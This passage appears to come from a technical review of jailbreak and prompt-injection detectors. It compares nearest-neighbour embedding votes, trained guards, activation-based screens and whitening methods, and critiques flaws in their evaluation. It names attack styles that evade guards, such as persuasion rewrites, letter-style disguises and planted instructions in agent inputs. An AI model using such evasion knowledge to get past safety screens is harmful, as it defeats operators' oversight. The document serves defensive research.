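| Vote, k = 1, NV-Embed encoder | 88.0% / 3.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random forest, Snowflake encoder | 78.1% / 0.9% | 18.7% / 0.2% | 95.7% / 0.4% |
| Random forest, NVE5 encoder | 76.3% / 0.9% | 70.3% / 4.6% | 99.7% / 14.3% |
| PromptGuard | 87.8% / 19.7% | 81.3% / 2.0% | 95.5% / 50.7% |

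The best-known result is from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from internet forums. The forest on Snowflake embeddings reached an F1 of 0.960, against 0.303 for PromptGuard. Both caught about the same share of jailbreaks, but PromptGuard also flagged half of the harmless prompts, which accounts for almost all of the difference. PromptGuard did better on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, with an F1 of 0.529 against 0.283 for the same forest. It also had higher recall and fewer false alarms there than the NVE5 forest. Meta has since replaced this version of PromptGuard, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest.

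On the study's own test set, the nearest-neighbour vote had an F1 of 0.793 and the Snowflake forest 0.833, but the vote caught more jailbreaks and raised more false alarms. The two methods also used different encoders. A neural network trained on embeddings from the vote's encoder caught 86.9 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 2.4 per cent, which is close enough to the vote's result that different thresholds could explain the gap. Compared with PromptGuard, the vote had about the same recall and a sixth as many false alarms, but its stored examples came from the same collections as the test prompts.

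*Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* tested only trained heads, not a neighbour vote. The researchers gathered 467,057 prompts, 23.5 per cent of them malicious, and set aside a random fifth for testing. Their best head, a random forest on OpenAI embeddings, had an F1 of 0.868 and an AUROC of 0.764. A DeBERTa guard from the company deepset had almost the same F1, 0.860, but an AUROC of 0.500, which is no better than chance.

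The guard's reported recall of 98.8 per cent and precision of 76.2 per cent can't both describe how well it detects malicious prompts. If they did, its false positive rate would be about 9.5 per cent and its AUROC at least 0.89. The researchers probably counted harmless prompts as the class to find. Since 76.5 per cent of the prompts were harmless, a guard that passed almost everything would get close to these scores while missing almost every attack.

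The random forest's precision and recall look like averages over both classes. If so, and if the researchers calculated AUROC from final verdicts instead of scores, the forest caught about 56 per cent of the malicious prompts at a false positive rate of about 4 per cent. That is better than the guards did in this test, but much weaker than a reader would expect from an F1 of 0.868.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, from October 2025, comes closest to isolating the effect of end-to-end training, because it used BERT both ways. It did not include a neighbour vote. These are averages over 30 random splits, on known kinds of jailbreak:

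| Features | Classifier | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fully trained | Trained with the encoder | 0.997 | 98.3% |
| BERT, separate from the classifier | Logistic regression | 0.912 | 81.0% |
| BERT, separate from the classifier | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.906 | 78.4% |
| Word counts | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.987 | 93.3% |

Training the whole network gave much better results than training separate heads on BERT's frozen features. But a classifier using word counts, weighted to favour rare words, did almost as well as the fully trained network. This suggests that the jailbreaks in these data share a distinctive vocabulary, which a network can learn without representing the meaning of the request. Plain BERT is also a weak choice of frozen encoder, since it wasn't originally trained to place similar texts close together. A sentence encoder might have narrowed the gap between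 full training and separate heads.

*Reflex-Guard* tested seven classifiers, and the nearest-neighbour vote had the lowest AUROC. The paper reports nearly the same recall for its best classifier (95.9 per cent) as for Llama Guard 2, an end-to-end guard (95.2 per cent). This comparison is weak because the paper takes Llama Guard 2's figures from earlier publications instead of running the guard on the same prompts.

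Neves and colleagues did not test a neighbour vote either. GuardNet's F1 fell to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, a balanced set of 200 prompts that were not in its training data. It caught 85 per cent of the harmful prompts but also blocked 53 per cent of the harmless ones. Blocking everything would have given an F1 of 0.667. Mistral 7B, a general language model that they asked to classify the same prompts, reached 0.828.

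Only the tests on Galinkin and Sablotny's own test set and the tests of kNNGuard compared a nearest-neighbour vote with an end-to-end guard on the same prompts. kNNGuard averaged an F1 of 87.4 per cent over topical and safety domains. The other results are for trained heads or guards, and a neighbour vote could do better or worse than either.

### Why the results conflict

Galinkin and Sablotny concluded that a general encoder with a separate classifier seems to work better than end-to-end training. The October 2025 study found the opposite. Differences in the tests could produce this disagreement even if neither design were better overall.

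The definition of "harmful" often differs between tests. Galinkin and Sablotny used ToxicChat to test for jailbreaks, which make up about 2 per cent of its prompts. Others use ToxicChat to test for toxic content, which makes up about 7 per cent of its test set. Blocking a toxic request that has no jailbreak wording is therefore an error in the jailbreak test but correct in the toxicity test.

Neves and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy with a prompt-injection guard from ProtectAI, which had an F1 of 1.000 on their 50 prompts and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. They attributed this to memorisation of public test data. But JBB-Behaviors comes from JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts are direct requests, which an injection guard is not meant to catch. An engineer can check for this kind of mismatch by relabelling a few hundred test prompts under each screen's own definition of what it should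 catch and seeing how many errors disappear.

Overlap between training and test data also inflates results. Galinkin and Sablotny took most of their training jailbreaks from a collection by Shen and colleagues, the same group that published JailbreakHub. They removed duplicates from the combined training data but don't report checking it against JailbreakHub. The Snowflake forest caught 96 per cent of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub but only 78 per cent of those held out from its own data, although screens normally do worse on outside data. All the miss rates they report for JailbreakHub are also consistent with a test set of 666 jailbreaks, and one of their other training sources has 666 too. These findings don't prove an overlap, but they make it hard to accept the F1 of 0.960 as a result on new prompts.

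In the October 2025 study, the researchers made variants of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. They don't say whether they did this before or after splitting the data at random. If they did it before, a prompt could be in the training set while its variant was in the test set.

Near copies of test prompts in the training data probably help a neighbour vote more than they help other designs, because the vote takes its labels directly from the bank. An engineer can measure this by finding each test prompt's closest match in the training data and reporting recall separately for prompts with and without a close match. If recall is much lower for prompts without one, the screen mostly detects prompts that closely resemble those it has stored.

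Removing copies isn't enough, because collections also differ in style. Fomin combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. Many contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly by recognising its source. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 89 per cent accuracy from a Llama model's activations.

To measure how much this matters, Fomin trained a head on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all the left-out prompts was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. This means a harmful prompt scored below a harmless one in about 1 of 11 pairs instead of 1 of 250. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 percentage points. Using the official test sets gave an AUROC of 0.997, so it did not correct the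 overestimate. Fomin also tried standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

The same test works for a neighbour vote. The engineer removes every example of one dataset from the bank, classifies that dataset using the remaining examples, and repeats this for each of the other datasets. The test requires no training, but the engineer must also choose any threshold and k from the remaining datasets.

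Often only one side in a comparison has trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. The random forests for detecting prompt injection learned from the same collections that supplied the test prompts, while the four rival guards were downloaded already trained. *Reflex-Guard* drew harmless prompts for both training and testing from AlpacaEval, so its heads could have learned to recognise that collection's style. A fair test either trains both designs on the same prompts or uses a collection that neither has seen. Running both tests would show how much of an advantage comes from the design and how much from familiar data.

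Default thresholds can have as large an effect. ProtectAI's F1 of 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold, although Neves and colleagues present it as the best result over all thresholds. JBB-Behaviors is balanced, so a threshold low enough to block every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667. The guard does rank harmful prompts somewhat above harmless ones, though its AUROC of 0.600 is weak.

In *Reflex-Guard*, the best head caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts at its default threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03. *Reflex-Guard* reports that the lower threshold caused no false alarms because no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. But the precision reported at 0.25 implies about 120 false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, which is impossible if none scored above 0.027. The researchers also chose the lower threshold using the same 60 attacks on which they reported its success. An engineer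 can avoid such problems by setting every threshold on one shared set of harmless prompts, then measuring recall and false alarms on separate data.

According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the documentation for Mozilla.ai's library of guards, the software treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, measure, method of choosing the threshold and test program. Few comparisons between separate papers would meet all five conditions.

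### Latency and current guards

Latency figures need the same care. *Reflex-Guard* reports a recall of 95.9 per cent at 37.6 milliseconds, but the recall is for its most accurate head, while the time is for a faster one and excludes some overhead. With all overhead included, the most accurate head took 69.8 milliseconds on average, and one request in a hundred took more than 460.

*Reflex-Guard* also combines recall and speed in an efficiency score:

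score = recall in per cent ÷ log₂(latency in milliseconds + 1)

Its best head scores 16.79 and its neighbour vote scores 13.91, compared with 11.90 for Llama Guard 2. The formula leaves out false alarms, so a program that blocked every prompt in 1 millisecond would score 100.

Neves and colleagues report that GuardNet takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than a general language model on the same machine, which implies about 20 seconds for the language model. Operators normally run such models on graphics processors, where a guard with 27 billion weights took 85 milliseconds in GLiGuard's tests. A useful comparison should time each screen from the arrival of the text to the verdict, using the same prompts and the hardware its operator would use. The slowest 1 per cent of requests matter as well as the average, because users notice long delays.

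*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) meets most of these conditions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. The comparison includes current guards such as Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron models, but no neighbour vote or other screen based on text embeddings.

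Each guard classified 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which includes disguised harmful requests, and 450 from XSTest, which has many harmless prompts with alarming words. To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent 450 of these prompts one at a time, so the times reflect the delay for a single user and not how many requests a guard can handle at once. It ran the guards on the same class of NVIDIA graphics processor, except OpenAI's moderation service, which it could reach only over the internet.

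Artificial Analysis found no single best guard, as some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. It tested each guard's final verdict without setting the guards to the same false positive rate, so part of this difference may come from the thresholds that developers chose. Its main score is the average F1 over the three collections. F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which differs greatly between the collections. A guard with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent would have an F1 of about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. The separate figures for recall and wrongful blocks are more useful than the average F1 for choosing a guard.

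Another comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples. A Qwen guard with 4 billion weights had the highest recall, 84 per cent, ahead of guards with 12 and 20 billion weights. The researchers treat recall as the critical measure because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. One miss may be worse than one false alarm, but in the example of a million prompts, a false positive rate of 1 per cent produces almost 200 wrongful blocks for each of the 50 misses.

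Public benchmarks and small private tests are not enough to tell whether a screen reaches a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. ToxicChat's test set has about 4,700 harmless prompts, so a screen at that rate would wrongly block about five of them on average, but the count could easily be two or nine by chance. An operator that needs such a low rate has to measure it on tens of thousands of prompts from its own service.

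## Harmless look-alikes and unseen types of attack

A neighbour vote is most likely to fail on prompts that have no nearby example with the right label for them. These include harmless questions on a dangerous subject, which are surrounded by harmful examples, and attacks of a type that nobody has stored yet. Trained guards have trouble with the same prompts, but for different reasons.

### Same subject, different purpose

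Suppose a care worker asks which cleaning products are unsafe to use together in a small bathroom, and someone else asks for help using the fumes to hurt a flatmate. The embeddings of the two prompts will probably be close together because the subject is the same.

A simplified model shows the effect on the vote. Assume that 90 per cent of an embedding's squared length depends on the prompt's subject and 10 per cent on its purpose. Prompts on different subjects have subject parts at right angles, and harmful and harmless prompts have purpose parts that point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of two prompts is then:

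similarity = 0.9 × (1 for the same subject, 0 for different ones) + 0.1 × (1 for the same purpose, −1 for opposite ones)

The care worker's question has a similarity of 0.8 to a stored harmful request about fumes and 0.1 to a stored harmless question about cooking, so the distances are 0.2 and 0.9. If the bank has two harmful examples about fumes, both at distance 0.2, and no harmless ones about fumes, a vote with k = 3 gives weights of 5, 5 and 1.11. The score is 10 ÷ 11.11, or 0.90, and the screen blocks her question.

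The opposite mistake happens if the bank has only harmless examples about fumes. The request to hurt the flatmate is then at distance 0.2 from two harmless questions. Even if the third neighbour is a harmful request on another subject, at distance 0.9, the score is only 0.10 and the flatmate request passes.

When the stored examples include both harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject, the subject affects the distance to both kinds equally, so even a small difference in purpose can decide the vote. In real embeddings, though, length, tone and phrasing also affect the distance between prompts, and differences in these can easily outweigh the difference in purpose.

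### Tests made of harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The XSTest and OR-Bench benchmarks measure how often a system wrongly rejects harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest contains harmless requests with words such as "kill" or "strangle". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of harmless prompts that the language model Llama 3 refused to answer. One was a request for how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and the other was a request for the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

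Guards also mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the harmless XSTest prompts that each of three language models had refused. It correctly classed 84 per cent of the prompts refused by Llama 2 as harmless, but only 50 per cent of those refused by Llama 3 or Qwen2. Because the test included only prompts that had already misled a language model, these results don't give the guard's false positive rate on the whole of XSTest.

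Ganguly and colleagues published results for OR-Bench in February 2026. Their own screen, Trust the Typical (T3), is the one that uses only harmless reference prompts. Its two versions differ in the last step of the calculation.

| Screen | AUROC on OR-Bench | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion weights | 0.891 | 14.8% |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.911 | 22.2% |
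| T3, one-class SVM | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| DuoGuard | 0.931 | 43.5% |
| PolyGuard | 0.872 | 53.2% |

The comparison includes the trained guards Llama Guard, DuoGuard and PolyGuard, but not a vote between harmful and harmless neighbours. Llama Guard had the fewest false alarms. Ganguly and colleagues suspect it overfitted to this kind of data, because it did much worse on their other tests, but they give no direct evidence of that.

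The rates in the last column may not match their definition. Ganguly and colleagues define them as the share of safe prompts that a screen flags when it catches 95 per cent of harmful ones. However, their rates on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, are all multiples of 1/520. This could be because they also tested 520 safe prompts, or because they actually measured the share of harmful prompts that get through when 95 per cent of safe ones pass. A lower rate is better in both cases, and the AUROC isn't affected.

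They also tried adding a language model's safety analysis of each prompt to the text before encoding. On OR-Bench this lowered the AUROC of the two versions from 0.911 to 0.859 and from 0.934 to 0.858. They think the analysis moved borderline harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. Even an explanation that a question about poison is harmless adds words about poison and safety to the text, and a sentence encoder may respond more to those words than to the conclusion.

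### When nothing in the bank is close

A new type of attack may be far from every stored example, but the vote still returns a score. Suppose the three nearest examples are at distances 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85, and only the second is harmful. The weighted score is 0.33, so the prompt passes at a threshold of 0.5. If the distances were 0.080, 0.082 and 0.085, the score would be the same. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves each neighbour's share of the total weight unchanged, so the score doesn't indicate whether the neighbours are near or far.

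An engineer can fix this by setting a maximum distance. If the nearest example is beyond the limit, the screen returns no verdict and passes the prompt to a slower guard or a human reviewer. The engineer can set the limit by measuring how far held-out harmless prompts are from the bank and choosing a distance that 1 per cent of them exceed. A service with a million prompts would then have about 10,000 without a verdict, plus any attacks beyond the limit. When only some of the neighbours are within the limit, the screen should count only their votes.

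A screen that stores only one class of prompt treats every prompt far from its stored examples the same way. The harmful-only bank of Alanova and colleagues lets such prompts pass because they resemble no known attack, while T3 blocks them because they resemble no known harmless prompt. With a two-class bank, the operator can set a maximum distance and choose what happens to prompts beyond it. This doesn't help with harmless look-alikes, which are close to stored harmful examples, or with attacks whose disguise places them among harmless prompts.

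A trained guard that has learned to detect requests for help in hurting someone may catch such a request on a subject that never came up in training. But it may instead have learned the style of its training attacks, such as long role-plays or orders to ignore earlier instructions. It will then miss a harmful request in a new style and may flag a harmless one in the old style. Its score is not a reliable warning of these errors, because a network can be highly confident about text unlike anything in its training data.

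### Withholding a whole type of attack

Researchers can test whether a classifier detects unseen types of attack by removing every example of one type from the training data and testing on those examples. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (October 2025) applies this test to BERT. The researchers labelled some of their jailbreaks by strategy and trained classifiers to label the rest, with an accuracy above 80 per cent. They then withheld each of the five most common types in turn, trained BERT end to end on the remaining types, and tested it on the withheld jailbreaks and a sample of ordinary prompts.

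| Withheld type | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 96% |
| Posing as a superior model | 1.00 | 100% |
| Claiming administrator access | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 0.99 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 92% |

The fully trained BERT still performed well on withheld attack types, but it was the only model tested this way, so these results don't show which type of model handles new attacks best. The researchers chose BERT for its results on known types, and the other models could rank differently on withheld ones.

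The withheld types were also not entirely new to the guard. Posing as a superior model, claiming administrator access and simulating a jailbreak are all forms of privilege escalation, so when one was withheld, the other two stayed in the training data. The researchers attribute the near-perfect scores to this overlap. Ethical appeal had no closely related type and the lowest recall, but the table of labelled prompts contains only ten examples of it. Because the automatic labels were sometimes wrong, a few examples of each withheld type probably stayed in the training data too.

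Different types of attack also shared vocabulary. The researchers found that jailbreaks often mention OpenAI, ethics and the rules a model is supposed to follow. A guard that had learned these words from role-plays could flag an ethical appeal because it contains them, without detecting any intent to get around the rules. An attack that avoids this vocabulary would be a harder test.

An engineer can test a neighbour vote this way by withholding one attack type from the bank, just as they could withhold a whole dataset. The distance from each withheld prompt to its nearest remaining example would also show how many attacks of that type would exceed a maximum distance and go to review.

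### A perfect score that did not last

A much less encouraging result appears in an appendix to a study of prompt injection from August 2025. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, tested the version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million weights before and after fine-tuning it on their own data:

| Guard and test set | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard, original set | 0% | 59% |
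| Fine-tuned guard, original set | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned guard, altered attacks | 0% | 85% |

For the altered set, the researchers changed the content of the attacks but kept the structure of the tasks. The fine-tuned guard then missed 85 of 100 malicious prompts. It had evidently learned incidental details of the original attacks.

The perfect score may also show only that the guard could memorise its training data. The researchers trained it on the same dataset, according to the appendix, which doesn't make clear whether they set test prompts aside. The results also don't show that fine-tuning made the guard worse on altered attacks, because the researchers didn't run the original guard on them. The original guard's 59 per cent miss rate may partly reflect its narrower target, since Meta designed it to detect explicit jailbreak techniques, which many injections don't contain.

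In the main part of the study, DataSentinel, another fine-tuned detector, similarly made no errors on the benchmark it came with but missed 49 per cent of attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for AI agents that use tools. In both cases, a perfect result on familiar data didn't indicate how the guard would do on other data. Wang and colleagues didn't test a neighbour vote, but it could fail in the same way if an attack's new content moved the attack towards harmless examples.

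The paper's own detector, PromptSleuth, uses a large language model to summarise each task in a prompt in two to five words, then checks whether each task relates to the application's purpose. For example, a request for a password in an email assistant's input would count as unrelated however the attacker worded it. On AgentDojo, the detector missed 3 to 5 per cent of attacks and blocked 2 to 3 per cent of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. A check took 1.8 seconds with the faster model, and most of that was the ordinary delay of calling the service.

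Look-alikes are a problem for this method too. Wang and colleagues mention two instructions, one to book the cheapest hotel and one to book the most expensive. If the user asked for the cheapest and an attacker planted the other instruction, the planted one is an injection, even though both fit the purpose of a travel assistant.

### Harmfulness in a model's activations

The tests with Mistral suggested that a jailbroken model's activations can still contain signs that a prompt is harmful. Zhao and colleagues looked for these signs at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's text, activations grouped mainly by whether the prompt was harmful. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that the chat format adds, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse the prompt.

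To test whether these patterns affect the model's answers, the researchers subtracted the average harmless activation at the first point from the average harmful one, then added the result to the activations of harmless prompts. When they asked whether the prompt could cause harm, the model's answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the corresponding difference for refusal generally left the answer at "No". Harmfulness and refusal therefore seem to have partly separate effects inside the model, which would explain how a jailbreak can suppress a refusal without removing the signs of harm.

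Their classifier, Latent Guard, uses this difference. It compares the vector h at the end of the user's text with the average harmful vector m₁ and the average harmless vector m₀ at each layer:

score = average over all layers of [cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)]

A positive score means harmful. The averages come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. This is a centroid rule, so it involves neither a neighbour vote nor gradient training. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3, an end-to-end guard with eight billion weights, on jailbreaks that had succeeded against each language model:

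| Language model | Screen | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates | Machine-generated strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 41.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 65.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 50.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 75.0% | 53.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8% | 91.4% | 97.8% |

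A screen can do much better than another on one new type of attack but much worse on a different type. Persuasion jailbreaks rewrite a blunt request as a reasoned appeal, so they lack the usual signs of an attack. On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75 per cent of these prompts and Llama Guard caught 17.8 per cent. On jailbreak templates for the same model, Latent Guard caught 53.5 per cent and Llama Guard caught 91.4 per cent.

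Latent Guard also correctly classed between 78.5 and 100 per cent of the wrongly refused XSTest prompts as harmless, compared with Llama Guard's 50 to 84 per cent. It had an advantage because the harmless examples it averaged came from a pool that included other XSTest prompts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Latent Guard can fail on prompts outside the domains of its examples. Their comparison doesn't include a false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and a different threshold could change the results for both screens.

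The persuasion result favours using a language model's internal representations over a guard's classification of the text, at least for this kind of attack. Latent Guard's rule is so simple that most of its advantage must come from the vectors, which reflect the language model's safety training. A sentence encoder has had no such training, so it might well place a persuasive appeal near ordinary essays and letters, and a vote among those neighbours would let the appeal through. The experiment therefore does not support nearest-neighbour voting on sentence embeddings. Voting on the language model's activations might work as well as using centroids, but Zhao and colleagues tested neither voting method.

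Using activations doesn't solve the problem completely. Some persuasion prompts changed the signs of harm as well as the refusal, which may be why Latent Guard missed a quarter of them on Qwen2 and more than half on Llama 2. The signs of harm were more stable under fine-tuning attacks. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests, it began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

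### Modelling only permitted text

T3 avoids the problem of unseen attacks by learning only from harmless prompts. These reference prompts come from three public collections of instructions, and T3 encodes each prompt with three sentence encoders.

For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It draws another ball around the new prompt, large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the prompts under test. It then computes four numbers, two of which share their names with ordinary accuracy measures but mean something else here:

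- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies in at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie in the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt lies in that ball, and 0 otherwise.

Each reference ball holds about k of the m reference prompts. An ordinary harmless prompt therefore has roughly a k ÷ m chance of falling in any given ball, and on average it falls in about k balls. A prompt from an empty region falls in few or none. Unlike a single distance limit, this test adjusts to how densely the reference prompts cover each region.

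The three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 learns from harmless prompts alone which combinations of these numbers are normal. One version fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and the other fits a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the data. Because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts under test, the same prompt could get different scores in different batches. An operator who screens one prompt at a time would need a fixed set of prompts to compare it with.

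Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 against several trained guards. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Source of harmful text | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive social-media posts | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.783 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.850 |
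| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.801 |

T3 is far ahead on the offensive posts in OffensEval, but PolyGuard does better than both versions of T3 on HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest. In each test, the harmful text came from the named collection and the safe text came from held-out instructions like those in the reference set. T3 could therefore do very well on OffensEval just by separating social-media posts from instructions to an assistant. A friendly post would probably look unusual too, but the test had none. If the XSTest figures come from the same set-up, they show that T3 has trouble recognising harmful requests in short, plain language, but they provide no evidence about harmless look-alikes.

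The main objection to the approach is that it can flag harmless text for being unusual and miss harmful text that looks ordinary. NNGuide, an older outlier detector in the same comparison that uses nearest neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.162 on MaliciousInstruct. This means it ranked the harmful request as more typical than the harmless one in about 84 per cent of pairs, perhaps because a short, direct request for harm has the same form as most instructions in the reference set.

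The first half of the objection matters more in real traffic, where harmful prompts are rare. Suppose that among the million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, 2 per cent of the harmless ones are unusual because they contain poetry, dialect, computer logs or a rare language. A screen that blocked everything unusual would block almost 20,000 harmless prompts, or about 20 for every harmful prompt, even if it caught all the attacks.

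Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as questions from someone who wants to learn. They conclude that T3 can detect attacks designed to resemble safe questions. But HILL prompts may share a recognisable style, and without genuine study questions in the same style for comparison, it isn't clear whether T3 detected the harm or the style. On Anthropic's pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, T3 and all the other methods scored about 0.5, which is chance. Many of the preferred answers contain offensive language, and the two answers in a pair can differ by a single word.

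The approach makes more sense for an assistant with a narrow purpose, because most prompts that are unusual for it are also outside its task. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly every method worked very well when the reference set contained only mathematics and the other prompts were about subjects such as cooking or philosophy. But a harmful request on a permitted topic could still pass, as with the export-control chatbot.

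Rachmil, Betser and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, applied the same idea to company policies in December 2025. Their method judges whether a conversation, including the assistant's reply, follows the policy, so it isn't a prompt screen in its published form. It takes the last token's activation x from one layer of a language model, subtracts the average μ of permitted conversations, and rescales the result:

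y = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ(x − μ)  and  score = ‖y‖

The columns of V are the main directions in which permitted conversations vary, and Λ contains the variance in each direction. The rescaling, called whitening, gives every direction a variance of one. The score is therefore the Mahalanobis distance from the permitted average, measured in the directions the method keeps. The method classifies a conversation as a violation if its score is above the threshold.

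The method keeps only the 15 directions with the most variation, because each policy category has at most 80 permitted examples and each vector has thousands of numbers. This can hide a violation that differs from permitted conversations in a discarded direction. Suppose permitted conversations have a typical spread of 4 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and a new conversation differs from the average by 0 in the first and 3 in the second. Its score is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 with both directions, which is clearly unusual, but 0 if the method keeps only the first.

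On DynaBench, a set of conversations with written company policies, whitening reached an F1 of 82.2 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B and 74.3 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. DynaGuard, a fine-tuned guard with eight billion weights, reached 73.1 per cent. With direct access to the activations, whitening took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation, compared with 2.71 seconds for DynaGuard. The comparison was uneven because Rachmil and colleagues fitted whitening to compliant and non-compliant examples that a language model wrote for each rule in the DynaBench policies. DynaGuard was trained on a separate set and had to apply the test policies from their text. Rachmil and colleagues also used violations to choose the layer and the threshold, so the method doesn't rely on permitted text alone.

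A policy violation can look ordinary. In one example, a customer of a landscaping company asks for a discount of about 15 per cent, and the assistant politely refuses. This is a violation because the policy requires the assistant to grant discounts of up to 15 per cent on request, but refusing a discount is normal in most companies.

The results also depended on how narrowly the researchers defined "permitted". The AUROC was 0.84 with separate averages and directions for each of 12 policy categories, but fell to 0.67 with one shared set. Harmless prompts to a general chatbot vary much more than conversations in these categories, so a single model of permitted text would probably separate them from harmful prompts even less well.

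## Updating the screen after a new attack

When an operator learns of a new type of attack, an engineer can encode an example and add it to a neighbour screen's bank in seconds, while a trained guard may need hours of training. With either design, someone also has to confirm the attack, label examples and test the result, and faster computation doesn't shorten that work.

### From a report to a release

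Suppose a user reports that a chatbot gave advice on using fumes to hurt a flatmate because the request was written in the style of a nineteenth-century letter. The operator reruns the prompt and checks both the screen's score and the model's answer. If the screen passes the prompt but the model refuses it, the update is less urgent. If the screen now blocks it, the fault may lie elsewhere, such as in an application that still uses an old version of the screen.

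Next, the operator works out whether the attack is new in style or in subject. This one has a new style, so the screen needs examples of many kinds of harm written as letters.

A search through logged prompts can find more cases. Ming and colleagues (August 2026) use nearest neighbours for this search, though the guard they describe is a trained network, which Sangfor retrains repeatedly in production. For each logged conversation, they compute the average cosine distance to its ten nearest training examples. They keep the conversation if its average is higher than 99 per cent of the averages computed the same way among the training examples. They then cluster the conversations they kept and send clusters of at least 30 to human reviewers. A rare attack may take a long time to reach 30 conversations, so the operator still needs reports from users.

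Reviewers then label the cases under the written policy and set some aside for testing before anyone generates variants.

A language model can write the variants, which for this attack would be both harmful and harmless requests in the form of letters.

Adding variants of a reported attack helps because a single stored example may be outvoted by harmless neighbours. Suppose k = 13 and the engineer adds only the reported letter. A new harmful letter might be at distance 0.1 from it and at 0.5 from twelve harmless examples. The harmful weight is 10 and the harmless weight is 24, so the score is 0.29 and the letter passes at a threshold of 0.5. If the engineer also adds four variants, each at distance 0.2 from the new letter, the harmful weight rises to 30. The eight remaining harmless neighbours have a total weight of 16, so the score is 0.65, which is above the threshold.

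The two designs differ mainly in how the new examples take effect and how much the engineer must test again:

| Step | Plain neighbour vote | Trained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Use the examples | Encode them and add them to the bank | Add them to the training data and train |
| Test on the attack | Withheld cases and altered versions | The same |
| Test on harmless traffic | Only prompts with a new neighbour can get a new score | Any prompt can get a new score |
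| Release | Switch to the new bank and threshold | Switch to the new weights and threshold |
| Go back | Restore the old bank and threshold | Restore the old weights and threshold |

In a plain vote among the k nearest text embeddings, adding a harmful example can never lower a prompt's score. The new example either has no effect or replaces the most distant of the k neighbours. If that neighbour was harmless, the harmless weight falls. If it was harmful, the new example is closer and carries more weight. After adding only harmful examples, the engineer therefore needs to check only for harmless prompts that the screen newly blocks. Adding harmless examples can lower scores, so the engineer must then also retest known attacks.

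This shortcut doesn't work for kNNGuard's activation vote, because the averages, spreads and layer weights depend on the whole bank. The shortcut doesn't work for a trained head or a guard network either.

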